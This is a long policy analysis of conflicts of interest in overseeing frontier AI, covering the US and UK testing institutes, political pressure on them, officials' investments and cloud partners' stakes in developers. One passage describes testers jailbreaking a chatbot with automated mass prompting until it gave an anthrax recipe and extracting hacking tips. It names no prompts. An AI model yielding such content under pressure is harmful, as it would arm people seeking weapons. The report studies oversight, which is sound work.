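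Officials who test AI models may learn that some findings are unwelcome. Once a cabinet secretary has called a company a threat to national security, a civil servant who tests its model and finds nothing unusual contradicts the secretary. There is no public evidence that anyone changed a test result for this reason. But Collin Burns lost the top job at CAISI the month after the designations, reportedly over ties to Anthropic.

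The consequences of disagreeing with the government can also ease quickly. In June the administration restricted two of Anthropic's newest models, then lifted the restrictions within weeks after negotiations. Trump had dinner with Amodei on 27 September, two days after the Pentagon won in the appeals court, and afterwards said that Amodei's views on safety were "much different" from the media's portrayal. The change was good for Anthropic, but a company whose treatment depends on the president's opinion of its chief executive still has reason to avoid further disputes.

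### Promoting the industry

The British government has promoted three developers whose models its institute tests. It signed voluntary agreements with Anthropic in February 2025, OpenAI in July and Google DeepMind in December. All three covered the use of AI in public services or the wider economy. The government hoped for better services, investment and scientific research, and the companies gained a route to public-sector customers. The government announced the Anthropic agreement on the day it renamed AISI the AI Security Institute.

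The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology signed these agreements, runs AISI and is also a customer. Its developers' note *Use Anthropic SDK for Anthropic model invocations* records how they connected GOV.UK Chat, an assistant that answers questions about government services, to Claude models on Amazon's cloud. If AISI found a serious fault in Claude, the department might have to explain why it had used the model in a public service.

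The conflict is most likely to affect what AISI publishes and what ministers do about it. So far, no public evidence links any of the agreements to a softened finding. The agreements may help testing, because those with OpenAI and Google DeepMind included closer work with AISI. Signing with three rivals gives ministers less reason to favour one of them, but more reason to avoid a finding that would make the public distrust all three.

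Trump announced the Stargate data-centre project at the White House in January 2025 with the heads of OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle. The companies planned to invest up to $500 billion over four years. The money was private, but Trump promised to use emergency powers to help them build, and his administration gained a prominent example of American investment in the race with China. If the government blocked an OpenAI model, it could reduce demand for those data centres and embarrass Trump.

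The White House still asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 in 2026. This is good evidence that public support for a developer does not always lead to leniency. The evidence would be stronger if outsiders knew what the tests had found and whether a less favoured company would have faced a stricter limit.

In an earlier case, France defended Mistral during negotiations over the EU's AI Act. Mistral, a Paris company founded in 2023, was Europe's best hope for a rival to OpenAI. In November 2023, late in the negotiations, France joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for the general-purpose models that companies like Mistral build. They proposed codes of conduct instead, with no penalties at first. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who had become an adviser to Mistral and a shareholder in it, campaigned against strict rules.

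The final law kept binding duties for these models, with the heaviest duties on the most powerful models. France's position clearly suited Mistral, but it is harder to show that the company caused it. President Macron already wanted a French AI industry, and Germany had a developer of its own, Aleph Alpha. The case is therefore suggestive rather than proven under Carpenter and Moss's strict definition. Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft in February 2024, which weakened the argument that lighter rules would protect Europe's independence from American technology companies.

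### Officials with investments of their own

A private shareholding can affect an official's judgement even when the government has nothing to gain. US law makes it a crime for executive-branch officials to take a substantial part in a matter that affects their own finances. The official who appointed them can waive the rule after deciding that the interest is too small to affect their work. The appointing official usually wants the appointee to stay, so this check is not very independent.

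David Sacks, a venture capitalist, became Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in 2025 as a special government employee, a temporary status that allows people to keep outside jobs. The White House gave him separate waivers for the two subjects. In November 2025 The New York Times reported that he still had 708 technology investments, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. Many were software companies that used AI but did not develop frontier models. Sacks denied any conflict of interest.

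Sacks favoured light regulation, and in October 2025 he accused Anthropic of spreading fear to get rules that would suit it. He held such views before taking office, so the investments alone do not explain them. He has also warned against government stakes in AI companies, mostly from a libertarian dislike of state ownership, according to Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026). By June 2026 his time as a special employee had run out, but he remained a White House adviser.

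Elon Musk's conflict was more direct. He owned xAI, a frontier developer, while leading the administration's cost-cutting drive as a special government employee in early 2025. The White House said he would step aside from any matter that posed a conflict, which left him to identify the conflicts. In July 2025, after he had left, the Pentagon awarded xAI a contract worth up to $200 million. It gave contracts of the same size to OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, so the award is weak evidence of special treatment.

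Musk had influence even without a government post. In December 2025 he visited the Oval Office, where Trump spent hours questioning xAI's chatbot Grok, according to a TIME report relayed by the Ukrainian news site 24tv.ua. Musk was by then a private citizen, so the conflict-of-interest law for officials no longer applied to him.

It does not apply to the president. Trump has held Nvidia shares worth tens of millions of dollars. In November 2026 Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive, reportedly after intense lobbying by the White House (Mint, *‘Maybe I should do it’*, 2026). Trump said that Huang was vital to America's lead over China, and the White House told CBS News that outside institutions manage the president's investments. Both statements may be true, but an informed outsider could reasonably doubt whether a decision that hurt Nvidia would be considered fairly.

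## How government testing institutes get access and lose their voice

In 2026, CAISI kept its access to American models but lost much of its freedom to publish, reportedly on orders from the White House. Developers show CAISI and AISI their unreleased models voluntarily, so there is also a risk that a developer will withhold its next model after a bad report.

### How a voluntary test works

Government institutes get access to models through agreements with developers. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency. NIST made early agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to receive their major new models before and after public release. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), those agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and left out some frontier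 developers. Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI agreed to testing in May 2026.

The institute then gets more access than a paying customer would. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* says that Anthropic and OpenAI supplied non-public tools and details of their safeguards. A tester who knows how a safeguard works can look for its weak points instead of guessing. But the institute's researchers do not learn how developers train their leading models, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). So they may be unable to tell whether a developer trained a model on tasks like those in the test.

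The Times described four AISI experts trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. The chatbot refused until they used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts, then gave them a list of materials and a recipe. The same team needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. AISI shares such results with the developer, which tries to fix the fault and reports back. The developer therefore sees a finding before the public does, and some findings go only to certain companies and government agencies.

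A tester can find one hole in a safeguard quickly, but measuring what a model can do takes longer. AISI has models attempt a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Digital Today reported that GPT-5.5 completed the attack in two of ten attempts. If that is its true success rate, a tester with time for only one attempt would have had an 80 per cent chance of missing the ability.

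### The June 2026 executive order

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which called for a voluntary system of pre-release review. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model", which depends on the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks and similar tasks. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. The order says that none of this authorises a licensing requirement.

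The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides which models qualify, using a classified benchmark that the NSA develops with the Treasury and the government's cybersecurity agency. They must consult the commerce secretary, who acts through NIST's director, but the order doesn't mention CAISI.

The government originally proposed a 90-day review period, according to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) recounts that Trump was due to sign an earlier draft on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks raised concerns.

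The order gives developers an official route to early review, but the Congressional Research Service pointed out that major developers could decline to take part, that officials might define covered models too narrowly, and that the review period might be too short to find the risks. Access also comes with nondisclosure terms. The agencies are to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order does not commit them to sharing anything with the public.

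The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objected that the NSA both sets the standard and judges models by it, with no outside check. It proposed that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers' money, but they do depend on the Defense Department, which also contains the NSA and has designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The NSA may also want to use the models it assesses. By April it was reportedly already using Mythos, Anthropic's model with unusually strong hacking abilities.

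The White House finished the resulting framework in August but kept it secret. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September. The White House's cyber office still declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

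### CAISI loses two directors and its public voice

Collin Burns started as CAISI's director on Monday 20 April and was out by Thursday. The Commerce Department confirmed that it had instead chosen Chris Fall, who ran the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. A department official thanked Burns and said it had decided to go in a different direction, according to Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*. The department gave no reason. People who spoke anonymously to The Washington Post said the White House objected to Burns's time at Anthropic, according to the Post account quoted in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026).

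CAISI announced its agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI in early May. On 5 May Fall said that independent and rigorous measurement was essential to understanding frontier AI, according to Expansión's *Trump impone el "filtro" del gobierno* (2026). Later that month the announcement disappeared from the department's website without explanation. Anonymous sources quoted in *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times, said White House officials had told CAISI to take it down while they completed the executive order. The deletion didn't end the agreements, and CAISI went on testing models.

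The same report revealed the halt to published assessments in June. Its sources said that Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and other officials had told CAISI to stop publishing while they carried out the order. A White House spokeswoman neither confirmed nor denied the instruction in her quoted reply, which said that many agencies contributed to the president's AI policy and that Cairncross was doing excellent work.

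Security is a plausible motive, because a detailed account of a model's hacking abilities could help attackers. Some officials instead saw an attempt by Cairncross and his allies to gain more control over testing. The two motives are compatible, and neither requires pressure from developers. OpenAI urged officials to preserve CAISI's power and publicly called for it to have more resources. OpenAI may have been acting partly in its own interest, since developers had reason to fear that security agencies would delay their releases, and they already knew CAISI's staff.

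Fall resigned on 20 July, after three months. A Commerce official told Axios's *Scoop* (2026) that the appointment had always been temporary. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but the post was still vacant in November. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, later wrote that the White House had reportedly ousted both Burns and Fall. The department's account and Axios's reporting support only a resignation in Fall's case.

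### What CAISI still published

The halt was partial. CAISI assessed GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June, and on 23 July it published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), about another Chinese model. In the simulated network attack, Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, while the most capable American models completed 28.5. The assessment reports the American models' results only as a group.

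The assessment also found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. It has no comparable result for American models because the testers had switched off those models' safeguards to measure their full abilities. That was a sensible way to compare abilities, but it meant the public received a specific warning only about a Chinese company's safeguards.

CAISI's own duties could encourage this imbalance. Its official page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists among them looking for hidden malicious behaviour in adversaries' systems and helping to ensure US dominance of international standards. In May, CAISI reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, was about eight months behind the leading American models and that the gap was growing. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* cited an index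 from the independent tester Artificial Analysis that showed a fairly constant gap. Different tests can produce different gaps, so this does not prove bias, but it does show why readers would want to check the work of an institute that has a duty to promote one side.

However, Khanna (2026) complained that CAISI had stopped reporting on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although Trump had told it to study both in his own AI plan. A policy of publicising only Chinese faults would not explain that omission.

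### Questions from Congress

On 26 June, the Republican senator Budd (2026) raised the missing reports in a letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) dated Congress's questions about the reports later, to August. Budd asked for CAISI to be allowed to publish as much of its research as possible, arguing that published findings helped other researchers and warned businesses about unsafe Chinese models. He also read the executive order as letting the NSA's director decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers.

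In a letter of 3 August (U.S. Senate, 2026), five Democrats asked which agencies judged a model's risks, by what standards, how a company could challenge a decision, and how the administration would treat developers with comparable models consistently. Two days later the Republican senator Jim Banks asked the Treasury about oversight of unreleased models (Sen. Jim Banks's office, *Sen. Banks Recommends Oversight of Unreleased AI Models*, 2026). On 13 August Khanna asked the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, to justify the directors' departures, the deleted agreements and the blocked reports.

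The letters show that members of both parties valued CAISI's work. They do not independently confirm the halt, because Budd and Khanna relied on press reports for it. A letter from a single member cannot compel an answer.

### A new name and a line to the White House

On 29 September Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official communications. CAISI became CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The order kept the government's existing definition of AI, according to Space.com's *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'*, so the new name reveals little about the centre's independence. The 2025 change revealed more, because when Lutnick dropped "safety" from the name, he said that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation.

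CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reports, citing an unnamed White House official at second hand, that in October the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. The official blamed the move on poor coordination with the Commerce Department. A senior Commerce official said Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre six months earlier. If so, their involvement began around April, before the halt to publication.

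The plan fits the informal reporting line that two former officials described to the Associated Press in November. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. The sources agree that control was moving towards the White House, but all of them are anonymous and no published order sets out the arrangement.

By early December the centre was publishing some work again. NIST listed a draft CAISSI guide to measuring how much AI improves what people can do, open for comment until February 2027. Such guidance is useful to other testers, but it is easier to publish than a finding against a named company.

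### What closeness to the White House could offer

There is a reasonable case for bringing the centre closer to the president. Transformer reported that CAISI had apparently tested Anthropic's newest model days before the government restricted it in June, but that its evaluations had little influence on the decision. Advisers and business leaders with access to the president mattered more. If CAISI's experts had been among those advisers, its evaluations might have had more influence. Supporters also hope greater prominence would bring the centre more money.

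An institute can have close political ties and still publish, as Britain's AISI does. Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, also advises the prime minister on AI, and Transformer credits AISI with more influence across government than its American counterpart. The dual role could make Leung reluctant to embarrass the prime minister, but it also lets Leung take AISI's evidence directly to the person who can act on it.

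The American arrangement has a less promising start, because one of the two officials the staff would report to, Cairncross, reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing. An informal reporting line also makes it harder for Congress to find out who gave an instruction and why. The extra money is not assured, since Congress controls the centre's regular funding. The public would benefit more from the centre's influence if the centre also had a written right to publish.

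### The two institutes compared

The table shows the position in 2026. Approximate figures for AISI's yearly budget and CAISI's staff come from the ratios in press reports.

| | CAISI (CAISSI) | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Funding for the year | $10 million from Congress, plus about $5 million from a loan | About $80–90 million |
| Staff | About 30 | About 100 |
| Power to compel access or stop a release | None | None |
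| Access | Voluntary, often with safeguards reduced | Voluntary, with safeguard details but no training information |
| Model assessments published since June | Mainly of Chinese models | Of both American and Chinese models |
| Place in government | Commerce Department, with a reported line to the White House | Science and technology department, with a link to the prime minister |

Press reports imply similar budgets for AISI but give different ratios between British and American funding, because they count the American money differently. The Associated Press says that the American centre gets about one-eighth of AISI's annual budget. It counted only the $10 million a year that Congress provides, which implies a British budget of about $80 million. Transformer says AISI has almost six times the American funding. It counted about $15 million for 2026, because it added half of a two-year, $10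 million loan from the US government's Technology Modernization Fund, which implies a British budget of about $90 million.

The New York Times gives a much larger figure, £360 million (about $480 million), without saying what period it covers. It is probably a total for several years, since at $80–90 million a year it would last five or six. Dividing it by one year of CAISI's regular funding would give a ratio of 48, which is almost certainly misleading.

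More money lets AISI run more tests but doesn't guarantee access or candour. Neither institute can make a developer hand over a model, although members of Congress have proposed bills that would put CAISI's role into law.

### Investments, salaries and former employers

Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, had been an early investor in Anthropic. When he took charge of the institute's predecessor, the Foundation Model Taskforce, in June 2023, he agreed to give up investments within its scope. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology lists four such investments in *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*: Anthropic, Conjecture, Lakera and Stability AI. He sold his shares in the first three and arranged to make no personal gain from Stability AI. He also sold an investment in Faculty, another AI company, although the department had not required him to.

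The sale price was the assets' value in June 2023, even though the sales came later, so Hogarth could not profit from anything that happened to the companies after his appointment. The condition was expensive because Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and possibly $900 billion by May 2026.

Hogarth must also stay out of procurement decisions involving companies in which he has a financial interest, and he may not share confidential information with his outside businesses. He remains a partner at Plural, an investment firm, but takes no part in its decisions about companies within AISI's scope. He gives up any direct financial interest in those companies, except as a minority passive investor in a collective fund.

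These protections are strong, and public enough for an outsider to assess, but they are incomplete. The exception for collective funds allows some indirect interest, and the official who agreed the terms runs a department that also promotes AI. Hogarth's published appointment ended in December 2025, although The New York Times still described him as chair in May 2026.

Burns had also given up Anthropic equity but still lost the appointment. Selling equity can remove a financial interest, but it can't change where someone used to work. If the American objection were a general rule, it would exclude many of the people best able to test frontier models.

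Both institutes rely on such people. AISI recruits from OpenAI, Google, universities and the intelligence agencies. Paul Christiano, who leads CAISI's AI safety work, once led research at OpenAI on keeping models in line with human intentions. AISI pays staff below its senior leaders up to £145,000 a year. Many turned down pay packages worth millions of dollars at AI companies for what some call a "tour of duty" in government.

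People who accept such a pay cut probably care about the work, which makes them harder to influence with money. But the pay gap also makes a later job in industry very valuable, and a "tour of duty" is usually temporary. There is no public evidence that the hope of an industry job, or the deference to former colleagues that Kwak's work suggests, has changed an AISI finding.

### Does voluntary access silence an institute?

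AISI's record is strong evidence that voluntary access does not completely silence an institute. It has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, including Claude and Gemini. In April 2026 it was the only government body outside the United States with access to Mythos, and it published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. It also named the models when it reported that GPT-5.5 succeeded on 71.4 per cent of its hardest cyber tasks and Mythos on 68.6 per cent.

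Developers have also published AISI's criticisms themselves. Transformer found that the reports accompanying GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities that AISI had discovered and none that CAISI had. OpenAI and Anthropic kept showing AISI new models after earlier tests exposed faults. CAISI's absence from the reports is harder to interpret, because CAISI may have reported its findings privately.

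Both institutes depend on the goodwill of many of the same developers, but only CAISI had to stop publishing assessments in June, so that dependence cannot explain the difference. Political control is the likelier explanation, since the reported instruction came from officials in CAISI's own government.

This evidence is weaker for findings that would do a developer more harm. Companies can repair a gap in a safeguard and take credit for the repair. A high score on a hacking test is a warning, but it is also publicity for a powerful model. None of these published findings included a recommendation to cancel a release, so they are little evidence of how AISI or a developer would behave if one did.

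AISI's private work could contain more damaging results, but outsiders can't tell. Even the anthrax demonstration was only partly public, because The New York Times agreed not to name the chatbot for safety reasons. This protected the public from people who might copy the attack, but it also spared the developer from criticism. If the developer refused to fix the fault, AISI could name the company publicly or warn ministers, but could not order it to act.

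## What cloud partners can see and stop, and what they stand to lose

A cloud partner can stop a model from running on its computers, which neither AISI nor CAISI can do, but it may lose a great deal of money by doing so. OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion of revenue in the three months to September 2026. That was more than Microsoft made from Xbox, from search and advertising, or from Windows licences and Surface devices (Bishop, 2026, *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*).

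### What a host can see

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposed that governments use cloud companies as intermediaries in regulating frontier AI, much as they use banks against money laundering. A bank checks who its customers are, keeps records and blocks illicit payments. A cloud company could do the same with computing power, and could also protect the models on its servers from theft. The proposal would affect few customers, because only a handful of companies can afford the tens of thousands of specialised chips that a frontier model needs.

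Cloud companies already collect much of the data needed for oversight, because they use it to bill customers and manage their machines. Heim and colleagues concluded that billing records and basic data on hardware use are probably enough to distinguish training a large model from running a finished one, and to estimate how much computing power each used. If a law required developers to report training runs above a certain size, a regulator could check their reports against the cloud company's records.

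A host can learn little from these records about whether a model is dangerous. It can't tell what data a developer trained on, or whether the developer ran a particular safety test, without access to the developer's code and data. Contracts usually keep these confidential, and customers often encrypt them. Heim and colleagues hoped that confidential computing would eventually let a developer prove such facts without revealing anything else, but the technique needs more research. A developer might also disguise a training run or divide its work among several cloud companies so that none sees all of it.

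The comparison with banks is weaker when the host is also an investor, because a bank rarely owns a quarter of a customer whose payments it checks. Heim and colleagues knew that many leading developers belonged to cloud companies or worked closely with them, and they wanted the rules to cover cloud companies' own AI work too. But they designed their scheme to enforce existing government rules. Their main American example was President Biden's executive order on AI, which Trump revoked in January 2025. Without such rules, a cloud partner largely decides what to look for and whom to tell.

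### What a partner can stop

Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell other companies' models through their cloud platforms. A partner that does this can test a model as a customer would, filter its answers or refuse to offer it. These tests can find dangerous behaviour in the finished model, but they don't reveal how the developer trained it or what more capable models the developer uses internally.

A cloud partner that refuses to sell a model does not withdraw it from the public, because the developer can still offer it through its own app or another cloud. Cutting off the developer's computers could halt training and shut down products that millions of people use safely, and the partner could face a lawsuit unless the contract allowed the cutoff. Cloud contracts commonly let the provider suspend a customer that breaks its rules, but a developer can dispute whether an unexpected ability in a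 model breaks any rule.

Microsoft showed in September 2025 that a host can act without reading a customer's files. It disabled some cloud and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry after The Guardian reported that the unit was using Microsoft's cloud for mass surveillance of Palestinians. Microsoft said it had relied on its own business records and had not looked at the ministry's content. These records were much like the ones Heim and colleagues had in mind, but Microsoft began its review only after the newspaper's report. Similar action against OpenAI would also cost Microsoft far more.

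### What a partnership adds

A cloud company that invests in a developer can learn things that one that only hosts it cannot. In January 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US competition authority, ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to supply information about their partnerships. The FTC's resulting staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), found that several cloud partners had access to a developer's core technology, in some cases with the right to test it. At least one partnership allowed employees of one company to work inside the other. One cloud company also saw weekly figures on its partner's revenue.

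Engineers who work alongside a developer's staff could notice problems that don't appear in billing records. But the cloud companies wanted this access to the developer's staff for commercial reasons. One described its partnership as a "bridge" until it had its own competitive models. A partner with its own models may also have a reason to judge the developer too harshly. Google, for example, has invested in Anthropic but also develops Gemini, so a damaging report about Anthropic's Claude could reduce the value of Google's investment while helping Google sell Gemini.

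At least one agreement between a cloud company and an AI developer let the cloud company's executives advise the developer, and at least one gave the cloud company advance notice of important decisions. Amazon and Google reportedly held non-voting shares in Anthropic. Microsoft had a non-voting observer on OpenAI's board until it gave up the seat in 2024. These rights let the partners raise concerns but not stop a launch.

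Some agreements also restricted where a developer could sell. In at least one case, the developer could not release a model through its own service before launching it on its partner's cloud. A partner with this right has to prepare for the launch, so it has a chance to test the model early. But a partner whose objections delay the launch also delays its own sales.

The FTC's staff anonymised their evidence and blacked out many passages, so readers often can't tell which company had which right. The companies' evidence ends in September 2024. The report did not assess whether anyone had broken the law. The law firm Troutman's *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025) called the report's significance uncertain under the Trump administration.

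Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided that none of the same three partnerships qualified for a merger investigation. It concluded in March 2025 that Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI's commercial policy since 2019 but did not control the company. It had earlier found that Google had no such influence over Anthropic, and that Amazon's partnership with Anthropic was too small in the UK to qualify. The European Commission decided in 2024 that Microsoft had not gained lasting control of OpenAI. These merger decisions don't establish that a partner can criticise a developer freely, because a company with no control over a developer can still lose billions when the developer does badly.

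### Shares, fees and cloud bills

OpenAI (2025) valued Microsoft's stake, then roughly 27 per cent of the company, at about $135 billion in October 2025. The stake had shrunk to 24 per cent by the end of September 2026, according to Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026), but its value had probably risen. At the $852 billion valuation reported in April 2026, that share would be worth about $204 billion. Microsoft had paid in $11.9 billion by June, according to its annual report, *Form 10-K* (2026).

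Microsoft also recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, about 7 per cent of its total. In the following quarter, the proportion was almost 11 per cent. These figures combine OpenAI's cloud bills with a share of its revenue, reportedly 20 per cent, and Microsoft doesn't publish the two separately. Bloomberg estimated that OpenAI accounts for more than half of Microsoft's AI revenue, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft’s AI business is booming*.

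By January 2025, Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic and Google $2.55 billion, according to the FTC's summary of public reports. Anthropic had agreed to spend at least $4 billion on Amazon's cloud services and at least $3 billion on Google's. Anthropic's value has since risen so much that the two investors could now lose far more than these sums.

The FTC's staff called this arrangement "circular spending" because much of the money a cloud company invests comes back to it as payment for computing. The arrangement also limits the cloud company's losses. One cloud company told the FTC that if its partner ran out of money, it could use the computers itself or rent them to someone else. Cutting off a developer therefore costs less than the size of the contract suggests, if other customers still want the chips.

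Some cloud companies now have a financial interest in developers that compete with each other. Amazon reached a $50 billion investment deal with OpenAI in 2026, and Microsoft has a stake in Anthropic. That stake added $3.2 billion to Microsoft's profit in one quarter, according to Axios' *Microsoft tops estimates as Azure passes $100 billion annually* (2026). Like Britain's agreements with three rival developers, these interests weaken the motive to favour one developer, but not the fear of a finding that hurts the whole industry.

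### What $281 billion of contracts puts at risk

At the end of December 2025, Microsoft had $625 billion of "commercial remaining performance obligation", which is revenue that business customers have contracted for but Microsoft has not yet earned. OpenAI accounted for 45 per cent, according to StatementDog's *微軟 (MSFT) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, a transcript of Microsoft's call with investors. OpenAI's part was therefore

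0.45 × $625 billion ≈ $281 billion.

Most of this probably came from the October 2025 agreement, in which OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's total had been only $392 billion at the end of September, according to its *Earnings Release FY26 Q4*.

OpenAI has yet to pay most of the $281 billion, and Microsoft must cover the cost of building and running the data centres out of it. At the 67 per cent gross margin that Microsoft's cloud business as a whole earned that quarter, about $188 billion would be left before research, marketing and taxes. The margin on OpenAI's contracts may well be lower. The FTC's staff found that some cloud companies gave their AI partners much larger discounts than certain publicly advertised ones.

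At its present rate of $10 billion a quarter, OpenAI would also need seven years to spend the $281 billion, and longer once the revenue share is excluded from the $10 billion. Microsoft is therefore relying on OpenAI to grow quickly or to keep buying for a long time.

Suppose Microsoft reported a fault, OpenAI delayed a model and OpenAI's sales fell by $2 billion. With a 20 per cent revenue share, Microsoft would lose up to $400 million. The delay would not directly reduce the $281 billion OpenAI owes. But if OpenAI withdrew a major model and investors lost confidence, OpenAI might be unable to pay and might ask for easier terms. Cutting the $281 billion by 5 per cent would cost Microsoft about $14 billion in future revenue. Microsoft says in its annual report that its estimates of contracted revenue allow for possible renegotiation.

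The $2 billion and 5 per cent figures are illustrative, but they show how much more a partner could lose from a finding that made investors doubt the developer's whole business than from a fault the developer could fix in a few weeks.

Microsoft's managers told investors that the other 55 per cent of the contracts came from a wide range of customers and had grown by 28 per cent in a year. Microsoft could survive the loss of OpenAI's business, so it is only partly dependent on OpenAI. But a manager whose targets depend on sales to OpenAI may be more reluctant to upset it than you would expect from Microsoft's total revenue.

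### Why a partner might look hard anyway

Microsoft received about 93 per cent of its revenue from other sources in the year to June 2026. Many of its customers are banks, hospitals and governments that trust it with their most sensitive work. If a model Microsoft sold them leaked their data or helped someone attack them, they would blame Microsoft as well as OpenAI. The damage to the rest of its business could easily exceed what it earns from one model.

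Legal liability adds to the pressure. A cloud company that sells a model under its own contracts may have to answer to customers for the model's faults, and a court is unlikely to be sympathetic if the company ignored obvious warnings. A partner also has its investment to protect, and can afford better engineers and more computing power than most public institutes.

These are strong reasons for a partner to test a model thoroughly but weaker reasons to publish the results, because fixing a problem privately protects the partner's customers and investment without alarming anyone. Liability can even discourage a company from writing down its doubts, in case the document later appears in court. Amazon's 2026 report on Anthropic's Fable 5 model shows that a partner will sometimes take a concern further.

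A partner's reputation is at risk mainly when outsiders can trace harm to a model it sold, so it has much less to lose from a dangerous model that the developer uses only internally.

### What the looser Microsoft and OpenAI terms changed

After OpenAI announced new funding and a partnership with Amazon, it and Microsoft said in February 2026 that the terms of their own partnership were unchanged. But Microsoft was weighing legal action over the Amazon deal, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal*. The two companies revised their agreement in April.

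| | October 2025 agreement | April 2026 revision |
|---|---|---|
| Where OpenAI can sell | Access for software developers only through Azure; other products through any cloud | Any cloud, but Azure first |
| Microsoft's access to research | Confidential methods and internal models, until 2030 at the latest | Only what Microsoft needs to sell products, after a wind-down |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | A share of revenue until a panel confirms artificial general intelligence (AGI) | A capped share of revenue until 2030 |
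| Effect of reaching AGI | Ends some of Microsoft's rights | None |

In the dispute over Amazon, Microsoft was prepared to consider suing OpenAI despite owning more than a quarter of its shares, which suggests that the stake did not make Microsoft afraid of OpenAI. But Microsoft was defending its own commercial rights, and a lawsuit that might have won it money is a poor guide to whether it would publish a safety finding that was likely to cost it money.

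The 2026 revision makes it somewhat easier for Microsoft to criticize OpenAI because it leaves OpenAI with fewer ways to retaliate. Under the original terms, OpenAI could have cut Microsoft off from its technology by declaring that it had built AGI, which the contract defines as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. The 2025 agreement required an independent panel to confirm such a claim, and the 2026 revision removed the threat. A person familiar with Microsoft's position told the Financial Times, in an article republished by The Irish Times, that "we gave up exclusivity in return for certainty".

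The cap on OpenAI's payments to Microsoft could also help, because once OpenAI's sales are high enough to reach it, a modest fall in sales doesn't reduce what Microsoft receives. Neither company has published the cap, so outsiders can't tell how often this will happen. Below the cap, Microsoft collects its share even when a customer buys OpenAI's models through Amazon or Google, so it would lose money if a fault drove customers to another developer's models.

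Microsoft's financial interest in OpenAI has not shrunk, even though its contractual rights have. Its revenue from OpenAI has grown since April, and it remained OpenAI's largest shareholder after the revision. Microsoft has begun to use a wider range of models, but The Next Web reported in August that an executive had told staff to use OpenAI's model by default.

The loss of access is clearer than the gain in freedom. The 2025 agreement gave Microsoft rights to OpenAI's confidential research, including models intended only for research or internal use. No government institute has a comparable right. These models may be OpenAI's most capable, and outsiders have no other dependable way to learn about them before release. No public evidence shows that Microsoft used its rights to check such models for dangers, so the public may have lost a possible safeguard more than a working one. Microsoft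 can still test the models it sells, and may learn more through the companies' joint safety board. But once the wind-down is complete, it will generally need OpenAI's consent to examine a model that OpenAI does not intend to sell.

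## How Microsoft reviewed its partners' models

Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint committee, the Deployment Safety Board, to examine OpenAI's new models before release. By several accounts, Microsoft tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India in 2022 without the board's approval, and the board did nothing about it.

### What the joint board reviewed

*Microsoft's AI Safety Policies* (Microsoft, 2023), prepared for that year's AI Safety Summit in Britain, gives the most detailed official description of these reviews. Microsoft dated the board's procedures to 2021, before any law required them. The two companies had agreed on "capability thresholds", levels of ability that triggered a review before a model's first release or its use in another product.

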